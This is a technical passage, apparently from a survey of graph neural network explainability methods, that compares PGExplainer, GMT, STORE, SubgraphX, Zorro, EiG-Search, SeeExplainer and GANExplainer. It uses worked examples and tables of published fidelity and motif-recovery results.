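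### Choosing the top k edges

PGExplainer outputs a score for each edge. To turn these scores into a subgraph, Luo and colleagues take the k edges with the highest scores. For their illustrations, they set k to the number of edges in the planted motif, or to 10 for molecules. Someone explaining an unfamiliar model would have to guess k.

Top-k selection always returns a real subgraph, but training may not have tested that subgraph much. Suppose a graph has 25 edges, about as many as a typical graph in BA-2Motifs. Five edges form a cycle and have a probability of 0.9 each, and the other 20 have a probability of 0.1 each. Selecting the top five edges returns exactly the cycle. But even if training used true coin flips to include or exclude each edge, the chance of drawing exactly the cycle would be 0.9^25, or about 7%, so a low average loss would mostly be evidence about other subgraphs.

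The original experiments measured motif recovery. PGExplainer beat the best earlier method by up to 13.0% on node classification and 24.7% on graph classification, but these results do not show whether the selected subgraphs reproduce the predictions.

### Hard masks with soft gradients

An explainer can instead run the model on a genuine subgraph at every training step. The usual technique is the straight-through estimator, which *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. In the forward pass, the model receives a hard mask of zeros and ones. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, the software treats each hard value as if it were the soft weight behind it. With h for the hard value and s for the soft one, the mask is

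m = stopgrad(h − s) + s,

where "stopgrad" makes the software treat the bracket as a constant. The value of m is therefore h, but its gradient is that of s.

That gradient is biased. Suppose an explainer always drops v–b and v–c and keeps v–a with probability θ. The average output is 0.5 + 0.381θ, so its true slope is 0.381. The straight-through estimator uses the model's slope at the sampled hard value, which is 0.210 with the edge and 0.500 without it, so its average at θ = 0.5 is 0.355. The error is small here and the sign is right, but the 2013 paper warns that the sign can be wrong once gradients pass through several layers.

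Training can still be useful despite the bias. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the technique to select reactions in a simulation and reports effective optimization.

### An average graph is not an average prediction

As with GNNExplainer, the model's output on the average graph can differ from its average output over sampled subgraphs, even for a single edge. With θ = 0.5, half of the sampled subgraphs keep v–a, and the model outputs 0.881. The other half leave v without any messages, and the model outputs 0.500, so the average output is 0.690. On the average graph, a weight of 0.5 halves the message from a, from 2 to 1, and the model outputs 0.731.

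At the temperatures that Luo and colleagues used, PGExplainer would get 0.730 for this edge at the start of training and 0.725 at the end. Both values are much closer to the output on the average graph than to the average over coin flips, even though PGExplainer samples.

Users sometimes use the average graph after training too. *Machines and Mathematical Mutations* (2024) applies PGExplainer to a GNN that classifies quivers, a kind of directed graph studied in algebra. The paper interprets the soft mask as the expected adjacency matrix and takes the weighted graph as the explanation.

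Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, turned the gap between the output on the average graph and the average output into a general theory. They study self-explaining GNNs, which select a subgraph and then predict from it, but the same mathematics applies to any mask of independent edge probabilities. If α_e is the probability of edge e and f(S) is the model's output on subgraph S, they define the subgraph multilinear extension as

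F(α) = Σ_S f(S) × Π_(e in S) α_e × Π_(e not in S) (1 − α_e).

The sum runs over every subgraph of the input, so F is the average output over all possible coin flips. "Multilinear" means that F changes linearly with each probability when the others stay fixed. In the example above, F is the line 0.5 + 0.381θ. The weighted graph instead gives σ(2θ), a curve that meets this line only at θ = 0 and θ = 1.

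Computing F exactly takes 2^m runs of the model for m edges, so most self-explaining GNNs run once on the weighted graph instead. Chen, Bian and colleagues argue that this shortcut fails for any GNN with more than one layer, even one with no nonlinear steps, because a message can cross the same edge twice, for example from v to a and back. An edge weight of 0.5 then multiplies the message by 0.25, whereas keeping or dropping the edge by a coin flip lets the message through half the time, which multiplies it by 0.5 on average.

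Their proof overstates this effect because it raises each matrix entry to a power separately. On a route that never repeats an edge, independence makes the two calculations agree. But nonlinear steps also add a gap, as the logistic function does in the one-layer example. In their measurements on BA-2Motifs and the Mutag molecules, the gap was smallest with one layer and tended to grow with more layers.

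### Averaging over sampled subgraphs

To test whether the gap affects explanations, Chen, Bian and colleagues replaced a model's learned edge weights with random ones of similar mean and spread, then measured how much the predictions changed, which they call counterfactual fidelity. The predictions of GSAT, a leading self-explaining GNN, changed only a third to a half as much as those of a model that averaged over sampled subgraphs. If randomizing the weights barely changes a prediction, the weights are a poor explanation of it. A large change is weaker evidence that the weights are a good explanation, since a model that is too sensitive to any disturbance would also score well.

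Their remedy, GMT, has two versions. GMT-lin applies the edge weights in only one layer and uses the unweighted graph in the others, so a message cannot be multiplied by the same weight twice. This takes little compute, but it makes the prediction depend less on the mask, because an edge with a weight of zero still carries messages in the unweighted layers. GMT-sam samples subgraphs, runs the classifier on each and averages the outputs, using straight-through gradients for training. For v–a with θ = 0.5, an average over 100 samples would typically be within about 0.02 of 0.690.

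Their hardest test was Spurious-Motif, in which the class depends on a planted motif but the training graphs also link each motif to a type of base graph. This link has a strength of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 in the training graphs and is absent from the test graphs. The table gives motif-recovery scores for models built on GIN, a standard GNN architecture. A perfect score is 100, and chance is 50.

| Dataset | GSAT | GMT-lin | GMT-sam |
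|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 98.9 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| MNIST-75sp (digits as graphs) | 80.5 | 83.0 | 86.5 |
| Spurious-Motif, 0.5 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 85.5 |
| Spurious-Motif, 0.7 | 73.0 | 76.5 | 84.7 |
| Spurious-Motif, 0.9 | 65.3 | 80.6 | 73.5 |

Sampling improves plausibility scores most where a shortcut is available, although GMT-lin does better when the shortcut is strongest. Plausibility scores are more informative here than usual because a model has to use the motif to do well on the test graphs.

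At a link strength of 0.5, accuracy also rose, from 47.5% for GSAT to 60.1% for GMT-sam. That gain depended on a second training stage; before it, GMT-sam's accuracy was 46.9%. The second stage freezes the edge scores and trains a new classifier on weighted graphs. The best-performing variants set the lowest weights to zero and left the rest fractional. With the same starting point for the classifier, this gave 58.8%, compared with 51.2% for a fully hard mask. GMT-sam's final predictions therefore still come from a soft mask, even though it learns its explanations from real subgraphs.

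Sampling also slows training. With 100 draws per graph, one pass through the BA-2Motifs training data took 6.25 seconds, compared with 0.70 for GSAT, though prediction after training was about as fast. More draws are not always better. Training can collapse to the same probability for every edge, and Chen, Bian and colleagues sometimes began with a single draw to avoid this.

GMT's larger limitation for explaining an existing GNN is that it trains its own classifier. An explainer can average a fixed GNN's outputs over sampled subgraphs, but it can't train that GNN to handle subgraphs that differ from its training graphs.

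### Retraining the model to accept soft weights

Chen, Ni and colleagues take the opposite approach in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*. They keep the continuous weights and replace the model that receives them, because a GNN trained on ordinary graphs was never trained on an edge with a weight of 0.3. They trained a GNN on BA-2Motifs and then varied the weights of the motif edges and the base edges. Accuracy was high only when both were near 1. In one example, the GNN classified the original graph correctly but misclassified it when the motif edges had a weight of 0.9 and the base edges 0.3, which are roughly the weights a good soft explanation would assign.

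Their method, STORE, builds a surrogate, meaning a second GNN that stands in for the original:

1. Train an explainer such as PGExplainer on the original GNN and mark the top 90% of edges in each graph as explanatory.
2. Give the marked edges random weights from a bell curve with a high mean, and the other edges random weights from one with a lower mean. The curves barely overlap: an unmarked edge outweighs a marked one about once in 1,000 draws.
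3. Train the surrogate on both the original graphs and the weighted copies.
4. Train the explainer again, this time on the surrogate.

The cycle can then repeat with the top 70% and the top 50%. Chen, Ni and colleagues tested STORE with five explainers, training a new GNN for each of ten runs. The table below shows PGExplainer's average motif-recovery scores, where 1 is perfect. The middle row is from a control experiment that gave every edge a random weight between 0 and 1, whether or not the explainer had marked it.

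| Method | BA-2Motifs | MUTAG | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer alone | 0.672 | 0.533 | 0.784 |
| With a surrogate, unguided weights | 0.631 | 0.513 | 0.763 |
| With STORE | 0.758 | 0.774 | 0.802 |

In the top row, PGExplainer's score on MUTAG is barely better than chance and well below GNNExplainer's 0.707 in the same experiment. PGExplainer's scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.326 on BA-2Motifs, so STORE's improvement there could be luck. STORE's gain on MUTAG is more convincing. GNNExplainer's scores changed only slightly, and on one of the five datasets the score fell.

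STORE's improvement depends on giving higher weights to the edges that the explainer has already chosen. In the control results, training on unguided weights did no better than using no surrogate, which suggests that unfamiliar weights are not the whole problem. The method is partly circular, because a surrogate trained to rely on the chosen edges makes it easier for the next explainer to find them again. Starting with 90% of the edges limits the damage from a bad first choice.

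STORE also did better on versions of Fid+ and Fid− designed to reduce distribution shift. On MUTAG, PGExplainer's necessity score rose from 0.042 to 0.060, and its sufficiency score, where lower is better, fell from 0.063 to 0.041.

Computing time is a minor drawback, since one cycle takes little longer than training the original GNN and explainer. But STORE needs the training data, and its explanations describe the surrogate rather than the original GNN. On the original, unweighted test graphs, the two models predicted the same class for 93.5% of graphs in BA-2Motifs, 82.8% in Fluoride-Carbonyl and 80.3% in MUTAG. For about one MUTAG molecule in five, STORE therefore explains a prediction that the original GNN did not make. The surrogate learns from the dataset's labels rather than the original GNN's outputs, so its training does not encourage it to reproduce the original's mistakes.

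Chen, Ni and colleagues prove that the two models share an explanation if both are nearly as accurate as any classifier could be and each graph has only one valid explanation. The MUTAG models probably do not meet the accuracy condition. The original GNN classified 77% of test molecules correctly, while the GNN that Luo and colleagues trained on the same dataset reached 87%.

The original MUTAG model often stayed accurate when the explanatory edges had low weights and the other edges had high ones. Chen, Ni and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may rely on the background of the molecule. After retraining, the surrogate relied more on the explanatory edges, so an explainer applied to it could highlight the expected chemical group and miss the original model's use of the background.

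## SubgraphX and Zorro: searching only among real subgraphs

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer learn weights and then apply a threshold to turn them into a subgraph. SubgraphX and Zorro, both from 2021, avoid that step by considering only real subgraphs. They test how the model responds to each candidate and return the best one they find. SubgraphX returns a connected group of nodes, and Zorro returns a set of nodes together with the features that matter on them. Both can miss the best explanation because a graph has too many subgraphs to test them all.

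### How SubgraphX searches

SubgraphX, the method in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore a small share of a graph's connected subgraphs. The root of the tree is the input graph or, for a prediction about a single node, that node's computation graph. Each branch removes one node and its edges. If the removal splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece, so every candidate is connected. A path ends when the subgraph is within the user's size limit.

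At each step, the search picks the removal with the highest value of

Q + λR × √N / (1 + C).

R is the score of the subgraph that the removal produces. C is the number of earlier paths that made the same removal, and Q is the average score of their end points. N is the number of earlier paths that continued from the current subgraph through any removal, and λ balances the two terms. The second term shrinks as C grows, so early paths spread out and later ones concentrate on removals that led to good end points. In the published experiments, SubgraphX returns the best end point after 20 paths.

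The search also saves time by considering only 12 nodes for removal at each step, chosen by their number of neighbours. On 50 molecules, it took 21.5 seconds per molecule when atoms with many neighbours were removed first, and 107.2 seconds when atoms with few neighbours were removed first. The faster order gave slightly worse explanations, with a Fid+ of 0.610 instead of 0.661.

Connected explanations are easier to read, but like GNNExplainer's largest-piece rule, they are poorly suited to a model that looks for separate groups. *EiG-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of p-dinitrobenzene, a carbon ring with NO2 groups on opposite sides. A connected subgraph that contains both groups must also include at least four of the ring's carbons.

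### Scoring a candidate with the Shapley value

The simplest score for a candidate would be the model's output on that candidate alone. SubgraphX uses the Shapley value instead, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player adds. The candidate S counts as one player, each node outside it is another, and the winnings are the predicted class's probability, f. If T is a set of outside nodes and P is the set of all players, the Shapley value is

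φ(S) = Σ_T [|T|! (|P| − |T| − 1)! / |P|!] × (f(T ∪ S) − f(T)).

The weights are equivalent to adding the players in random order and recording the average change when S joins.

In the worked example, node v has neighbours a, b and c with features 2, 1 and −1. Suppose the candidate subgraph contains v and a. Node v stays in throughout because the prediction is about v, so the calculation measures what node a adds.

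| Other neighbours present | Probability without a | Probability with a | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 1/3 |
| b | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.222 | 1/6 |
| c | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 1/6 |
| b and c | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 0.368. The first row is a form of the keep-only test and the last row is the removal test, so the Shapley value combines both tests with the cases in between. If the candidate contains both a and b, the value rises to 0.532. If allowed two neighbours, SubgraphX would therefore choose a and b, the same overconfident explanation that GNNExplainer's loss favours.

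Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of sets doubles with each extra player. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, put the number of model runs for a 30-atom molecule at about a billion. They cut this to 7,693 by using the fact that each atom's final vector depends only on atoms within the network's reach. Their method requires linear pooling and a linear output layer, and it scores atoms and groups of atoms without choosing a subgraph.

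SubgraphX takes a similar shortcut but produces only an estimate. It ignores nodes too far from the candidate to exchange messages with it, then averages over 100 random sets of the remaining outside nodes. Each candidate still needs 200 runs of the model, so a new step with 12 possible removals can take 2,400 runs.

For these runs, SubgraphX sets the features of excluded nodes to zero but keeps the nodes in the graph, because GNNs are sensitive to changes in structure. An atom with zeroed features can still relay messages between its neighbours. The search therefore never runs the model on the isolated subgraph it returns, and deleting the other nodes could change the score.

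In the 2021 experiments, SubgraphX had a higher Fid+ than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer at similar sparsity in five of six comparisons. PGExplainer was slightly ahead in the sixth, on BA-Shapes. On 50 molecules from BBBP, a dataset on whether compounds can enter the brain, SubgraphX averaged 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. However, the test favoured SubgraphX because it removed nodes by zeroing their features, which is also how SubgraphX scores candidates. The comparison also left out the keep-only test.

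### Zorro and random replacement

When features are zeroed, an explanation can also pass a keep-only test simply because the model predicts the same class when it receives no information. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with an empty explanation, setting every feature of every node to zero. The predicted class stayed the same for 8 to 50% of nodes, depending on the dataset and the model.

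Zorro replaces unselected values with random ones instead. Let X be the table of node features, and let M have a 1 for each selected feature of each selected node and a 0 everywhere else. The model receives

Y = X ⊙ M + Z ⊙ (1 − M),

where Z contains values drawn at random from those that each feature takes in the dataset. The score, which Funke and colleagues call RDT-Fidelity, is the share of draws in which the predicted class stays the same. All edges remain in place, so the test measures whether the selected features are sufficient but not which edges the model needs.

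In the worked example, suppose the replacement values are −2, −1, 1 and 2, all equally likely, and the model predicts the positive class when its probability is 0.5 or more. Keeping only a preserves the class in 81% of draws, keeping only b in 75% and keeping only c in 38%. Keeping a and b preserves it every time, since the sum is at least 1 whatever c's value. Random replacement breaks the cancellation between b and c that resulted in a perfect Fid− for v–a.

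Zorro builds its selection greedily:

1. It ranks the nodes by the score from keeping one node with all its features, and ranks the features by the score from keeping one feature on all nodes.
2. It starts with whichever node or feature scored highest.
3. It tries adding each of the ten highest-ranked remaining nodes and the ten highest-ranked remaining features, and keeps the best addition.
4. It repeats the third step until the score passes a threshold, which was 0.85 or 0.98 in the experiments.

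With a threshold of 0.85, Zorro would add a first in the worked example, find that 81% is too low, and then add b.

Funke and colleagues tested Zorro on three networks of research papers linked by citations. On Cora, one of these networks, a typical explanation of a standard GNN at the 0.98 threshold had about five nodes and 15 of the 1,433 features, and preserved the class in 97% of draws. Keeping the top half of GNNExplainer's weights left about nine nodes and 716 features but preserved the class in only 86% of draws. Zorro optimizes this score, so it should do better on it, and the results with zeroed features are more informative. With zeroed features, Zorro's explanations at the 0.98 threshold preserved the class for 87 to 100% of nodes across all datasets and models, compared with 58 to 95% for GNNExplainer's soft masks.

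A GNN retrained on only the ten features that Zorro selected most often on Cora reached 72% accuracy, compared with 79% when trained on all 1,433. This suggests that Zorro finds informative features, although a retrained network is weaker evidence about which features the original one used.

Zorro found between two and ten non-overlapping explanations for about half of the 300 nodes that Funke and colleagues examined in each setting. Each explanation was enough to preserve the prediction in most draws. Faber and colleagues warned that such redundancy can make a removal test misleading.

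### What the searches guarantee

SubgraphX and Zorro select only from the input, so their explanations never contain a node or an edge that the input lacks. Zorro also guarantees a minimum test score, because the full input always preserves the prediction and the search can keep adding nodes and features until the selection reaches that minimum.

That guarantee applies to the score measured during the search, which is estimated from 100 random draws, so a selection can pass by luck. When Funke and colleagues measured the finished explanations, those that had passed the 0.98 threshold scored 0.96 or 0.97. With only ten draws during the search, the final score on Cora was 0.88. SubgraphX has no minimum score, so it returns the best end point it finds even if that scores poorly.

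Neither search is certain to find the best explanation. A greedy search may miss two nodes that help only when both are present, because adding either one alone doesn't raise the score. Funke and colleagues found cases where no single addition raised the score, and Zorro then depends on its initial ranking. SubgraphX can miss good candidates because it follows only 20 paths. It also scores candidates with random samples, so two runs on the same graph can return different subgraphs.

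A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this limitation completely. *SliceGX* (2025) proves that, under its definition of an explanation, checking a candidate takes polynomial time but finding one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves a similar result for finding the smallest part of an input that preserves a neural network's prediction. This problem is NP-complete if the rest of the input takes fixed values, and probably harder if it takes random ones, as in Zorro. Even finding a part close to the smallest size is NP-hard. These results describe the worst case, so a search may still do well on ordinary molecules.

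Faster scoring helps but does not remove the need to search. In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) score a subgraph by adding up the contributions of all message routes that stay inside it. They cut the time per subgraph from 142 seconds to about 0.01 seconds for a seven-layer GNN, but they still use a greedy search to choose which nodes to include.

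### EiG-Search: selecting edges in linear time

SubgraphX is also limited because it selects nodes and keeps every input edge between them. Lu and colleagues describe a triangle of three nodes in which only two edges matter. SubgraphX can't keep both of those edges without including the third, but a method that selects edges can.

EiG-Search first removes each edge in turn and ranks the edges by how far the predicted class's probability falls. It then tests the top two edges, the top three and so on, and returns the set with the highest value of Fid+ − Fid−. The size of the explanation can therefore differ between molecules. Nitrobenzene has one NO2 group and p-dinitrobenzene has two, so one fixed size would not suit both.

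For a molecule with 31 bonds, EiG-Search needs roughly 90 runs of the model, one to score each bond and two to test each candidate set. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of edges, so Lu and colleagues call the search linear.

The combined score has a weakness, which is clear when the two formulas are written out:

Fid+ − Fid− = [p(G) − p(G \ S)] − [p(G) − p(S)] = p(S) − p(G \ S).

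The original probability cancels out, so matching it does not in itself raise an explanation's score. In the worked example, v–a alone matches the original output exactly but scores 0.381, while v–a and v–b together score 0.684.

Lu and colleagues report that EiG-Search had the best combined score on every dataset they tested, at a range of sparsity levels. EiG-Search optimizes that score, but adding its second stage to other explainers improved their results too. EiG-Search was also much faster than SubgraphX. The table gives average seconds per explanation from three studies, which used different hardware and graphs.

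| Study | Task | SubgraphX | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) | BBBP molecules | 77.8 | 16.2 | 0.02 | – |
| Funke and colleagues (2021) | Nodes in BA-Community | 4,895 | 0.30 | 0.05 | Zorro: 7.1 or 15.3 |
| Lu and colleagues (2024) | Mutagenicity molecules | 419.8 | 1.44 | 0.03 | EiG-Search: 0.14 |

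PGExplainer's times exclude training, which took 362 seconds in the first study and 977 in the third. Zorro's two times are for thresholds of 0.85 and 0.98. SubgraphX took more than an hour per node on BA-Community, the only dataset on which Funke and colleagues could run it. Despite the longer run time, only 72% of the nodes it selected there belonged to the planted motif, compared with 90 to 95% for Zorro.

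EiG-Search is fast because it considers only one set of edges of each size. If an unimportant edge ranks above an important one, every set that contains the important edge also contains the unimportant one. Scoring edges one at a time can easily cause this, because two edges that can replace each other matter only jointly, so both rank low.

### SeeExplainer: testing groups of edges

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, address these joint effects by removing groups of edges. Their explainer, SeeExplainer, dates from July 2026. It divides the graph into groups before testing any of them on the model:

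1. In a graph with n nodes, it takes the √n nodes with the most neighbours as centres and assigns the other nodes to them by a breadth-first search, which spreads outward one edge at a time.
2. It tries to split each group in two. If Q is a group's number of edges divided by its number of nodes, the split goes ahead when the two new values of Q add up to more than the old one. The process repeats until no group splits.
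3. It removes each group, and each edge between groups, and records how far the model's output falls.
4. It returns every group and connecting edge whose removal has a larger effect than the average single edge in the original graph.

The splitting rule works better for some chemical groups than others. A group consisting of one NO2 has two bonds and three atoms, so its Q is 0.67. Splitting it would leave a pair of atoms with a Q of 0.5 and a single atom with a Q of 0, so it stays whole. A ring of six carbons has a Q of 1, but two chains of three have a Q of 0.67 each, so the rule allows the ring to split. SeeExplainer can still return the whole ring, but only if both halves and the bonds between them pass the final test separately. The GNN doesn't influence the grouping, so the groups may not match the structures it uses.

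The threshold compares the effect of a whole group of edges with the effect of one average edge. If four edges have average importance and contribute independently, removing them together has four times the average effect, so the group easily passes. Chen, Xia and colleagues nevertheless interpret passing the threshold as evidence that a group's edges work together.

SeeExplainer had the highest Fid+ − Fid− on each of ten graph-classification datasets with each of two GNN architectures. The table shows some of the scores for GIN models, multiplied by 100.

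| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | EiG-Search | SeeExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 1.1 | 18.3 | 13.4 | 64.2 |
| Mutagenicity | 5.5 | 7.8 | 55.6 | 78.6 |
| DD (proteins) | 29.5 | 25.0 | 72.1 | 95.7 |

Most of the margins are large, but with the other architecture SeeExplainer beat EiG-Search by less than one point on DHFR, a set of potential drug molecules. The groups and the connecting edges both contributed to the scores. On Mutagenicity, the score fell from 78.6 to 50.6 without the edges and to 47.1 without the groups, though both changes also made the explanations smaller.

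The comparison did not hold explanation size equal. Chen, Xia and colleagues averaged the scores over sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.9, but SeeExplainer chooses its own size and returns the same explanation at every level. The other methods, including EiG-Search, which normally chooses its own size too, had to meet each level. The published results do not include the size of SeeExplainer's explanations, so some of its advantage may come from keeping more of the graph. SubgraphX and Zorro were not in the comparison.

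SeeExplainer's running time is also less certain than its stated complexity suggests. Chen, Xia and colleagues give a complexity of O((m + n) log n) for a graph with m edges and n nodes, but their analysis includes the grouping and not the GNN runs. Computing the threshold alone requires one run per edge, and each group and connecting edge requires further runs.

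## GANExplainer: a generator restricted to the input's edges

SubgraphX, Zorro and EiG-Search consider only subgraphs of the input, so they always return real subgraphs. GANExplainer instead trains a neural network that can propose an edge between any two nodes, then deletes every proposed edge that is not in the input. Li and colleagues delete these edges because an explanation "must be a real subgraph of the input graph". The deletion takes one multiplication and guarantees that no edge missing from the input remains. The evidence for the method's fidelity is weaker, partly because the published scores seem to measure how well explanations match the dataset's labels instead of the model's predictions.

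### Why a free generator invents edges

A graph generator typically outputs a whole adjacency matrix, with a number for every pair of nodes. Gem, an earlier explainer on which GANExplainer builds, does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into short vectors and then builds an output from them. Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, use a small GNN to compute a vector z for each node. Gem then scores nodes i and j as

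W[i,j] = σ(z_i · z_j),

where the dot product z_i · z_j multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The logistic function σ never returns exactly zero, so every pair gets a positive weight, even if the input has no edge there.

In the path 1–2–3, node 2 has an edge to each of the other nodes, but nodes 1 and 3 are not connected to each other by an edge. If nodes 1 and 3 have the same features, the encoder gives them identical vectors, because their positions in the graph are also identical. Their dot product is then a sum of squares, which cannot be negative, so W[1,3] is at least 0.5. With z_1 = z_3 = (1, 1) and z_2 = (1, 0), the missing edge gets a weight of 0.881 and each real edge gets 0.731. A water molecule has this shape, so the decoder could rank a bond between the two hydrogens above both real bonds.

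In GANExplainer, Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by treating W[i,j] as an edge's contribution only if the edge exists in the input. They write this condition as a formula.

### Multiplying by the adjacency matrix

GANExplainer's generator produces the weight matrix W, and the explanation is

Exp = W ⊙ A,

where A is the input's adjacency matrix and ⊙ again means multiplication entry by entry. The table shows three entries for the path, along with what an ordinary matrix product would give.

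| Entry | W | A | W ⊙ A | Matrix product WA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 0.731 | 1 | 0.731 | 1.762 |
| (2,3) | 0.731 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| (1,3) | 0.881 | 0 | 0 | 0.731 |

The matrix product gives the missing edge between nodes 1 and 3 a nonzero value because its (1,3) entry sums W[1,k] × A[k,3] over every node k. Node 2 has an edge to node 3, so it contributes 0.731 × 1. The product also gives the edge between nodes 1 and 2 a value of 1.762, which is not a valid weight.

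Li and colleagues write the operation with an asterisk, which could mean a matrix product or an element-wise one, but they describe each entry of Exp as the weight of the corresponding edge, which suggests the element-wise product. *ACGAN-GNNExplainer* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the method, labels the operation element-wise.

GNNExplainer also restricts its mask to the input's edges, but GANExplainer trains one network for many graphs. The restriction does not depend on that training, so even a generator with random weights would return only edges in the input. It also could not add nodes, because W has one row for each input node.

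### What the loss rewards

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator makes examples, and the discriminator tries to tell them apart from real ones. Most GANs start from random noise, but GANExplainer starts from the graph it has to explain. In the notation used here, the generator minimizes

log(1 − D(Exp)) + λ × (1/N) × Σ (f(G) − f(Exp))².

D(Exp) is the discriminator's estimated probability that the explanation is real, f is the output of the GNN being explained, and N is the number of nodes. Li and colleagues set λ to 2 for synthetic graphs and 3 for molecules.

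The first term of the loss falls as the discriminator scores the explanation as more realistic. The second falls as the GNN's output on the explanation approaches its output on the whole input. Unlike GNNExplainer's loss, it therefore penalizes an explanation that makes the GNN more confident than the whole input does.

The strength of that penalty depends on whether f is a probability or the raw score from which the probability is computed. In the worked example, keeping v–a and v–b raises the probability from 0.881 to 0.953. If f is a probability and λ is 2, this adds only 0.010 to the loss. The generator could more than offset this by raising D(Exp) from 0.50 to 0.51, which lowers the first term by 0.020. *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* describes f as the GNN's raw score. In the example, the raw scores are 2 and 3, so the same explanation would add 2 to the loss.

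The multiplication prevents invented edges, which neither term rules out. The earlier example with an invented edge to node d reproduces the GNN's output exactly, so its squared error is zero. The discriminator might learn to reject impossible bonds, but a bond can be chemically ordinary and still be absent from the molecule being explained. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complex generator could produce invalid explanations, and they present the discriminator as the remedy.

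The loss also has no term for explanation size. Li and colleagues describe the discriminator's "real" examples as the input graphs. If so, returning the whole input minimizes the generator's loss, because the output looks completely real and has zero error. In *Reliable and Faithful Generative Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe the same explainer as GAN-GNNExplainer and say that the real examples are important subgraphs found beforehand. That would push the generator to concentrate weight on fewer edges.

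In either case, the user chooses a number K and receives the K edges with the highest weights. As with PGExplainer, the loss is computed on the weighted graph, which the user doesn't see.

### Where the "real" explanations come from

GANExplainer takes its training examples from the procedure Gem uses to find important subgraphs. Gem deletes each edge in turn, records how much the GNN's error rises, and keeps the edges with the largest effects. For molecules, it also requires these edges to form a connected subgraph. Lin and colleagues base the procedure on Granger causality, in which one variable counts as a cause of another if leaving it out makes the other harder to predict.

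However, Gem measures error against the true label, which can give the wrong explanation when the GNN makes a mistake. In the worked example, the GNN predicts the positive class for node v. Suppose the true label is negative and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to that label. Deleting v–a lowers the error from 2.127 to 0.693, and deleting v–b lowers it to 1.313. Deleting v–c raises it to 3.049, so Gem ranks v–c first, even though v–c is the only edge that counted against the prediction.

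Li and colleagues show a molecule that may illustrate this problem. The GNN misclassified it, and the explanations from GNNExplainer and GANExplainer reproduced the wrong prediction, while Gem's did not. ACGAN-GNNExplainer avoids the problem by measuring the change in the GNN's predicted probability.

### The agreement test

Li and colleagues evaluated GANExplainer by prediction agreement, which they call explanation accuracy. On BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, the synthetic datasets from the GNNExplainer paper, they reported these scores:

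| Edges kept | BA-Shapes: GNNExplainer | Gem | GANExplainer | Tree-Cycles: GNNExplainer | Gem | GANExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.794 | 0.941 | 0.765 | – | – | – |
| 6 | 0.882 | 0.941 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.743 | 0.914 |
| 7 | 0.912 | 0.941 | 0.971 | 0.543 | 0.743 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.912 | 0.941 | 0.985 | 0.714 | 0.771 | 0.971 |
| 9 | 0.912 | 0.941 | 0.985 | 0.857 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| 10 | – | – | – | 0.943 | 0.914 | 1.000 |

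The GANExplainer paper says that its method gives the most accurate explanations "in all cases" on these datasets, but the method came last on BA-Shapes with five edges, the most demanding explanation size for that dataset.

The test sets were probably small. Every Tree-Cycles score is a multiple of 1/35, which suggests that the test covered 35 nodes. If so, GANExplainer's lead over Gem at seven edges is a substantial nine nodes, but many of the smaller gaps are only one or two.

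GANExplainer did less well on molecules. The table covers Mutagenicity and NCI1, a set of compounds that researchers screened for activity against cancer cells.

| Edges kept | Mutagenicity: GNNExplainer | Gem | GANExplainer | NCI1: GNNExplainer | Gem | GANExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.698 | 0.671 | 0.694 | 0.691 | 0.625 | 0.664 |
| 20 | 0.719 | 0.703 | 0.744 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.749 |
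| 25 | 0.744 | 0.774 | 0.765 | 0.757 | 0.796 | 0.791 |
| 30 | 0.783 | 0.795 | 0.786 | 0.800 | 0.813 | 0.827 |

GANExplainer has the best score in only three of these eight comparisons, and most of the differences are small. At 15 edges on Mutagenicity, for example, it trails by two of the roughly 434 test molecules. The larger sizes are also less informative, because an average molecule in either dataset has only 31 or 32 bonds, and keeping 30 of them hardly narrows down what the GNN used.

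In the 2024 paper, Li and colleagues report averages over five runs and claim the best results on BA-Shapes only "in most cases". With five edges, GANExplainer's score on BA-Shapes fell to 0.676, while Gem's stayed at 0.941. They also acknowledge that the method lacks fidelity and is not reliable enough on real-world data.

### OrphicX: generating graphs only during training

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2022) object in *OrphicX* that Gem deletes edges one at a time and so treats their effects as independent. OrphicX instead looks for causes in the autoencoder's compressed vectors. Each node's vector has 16 numbers, and training encourages the first three to have as much causal influence on the prediction as possible. Only those three determine the explanation mask.

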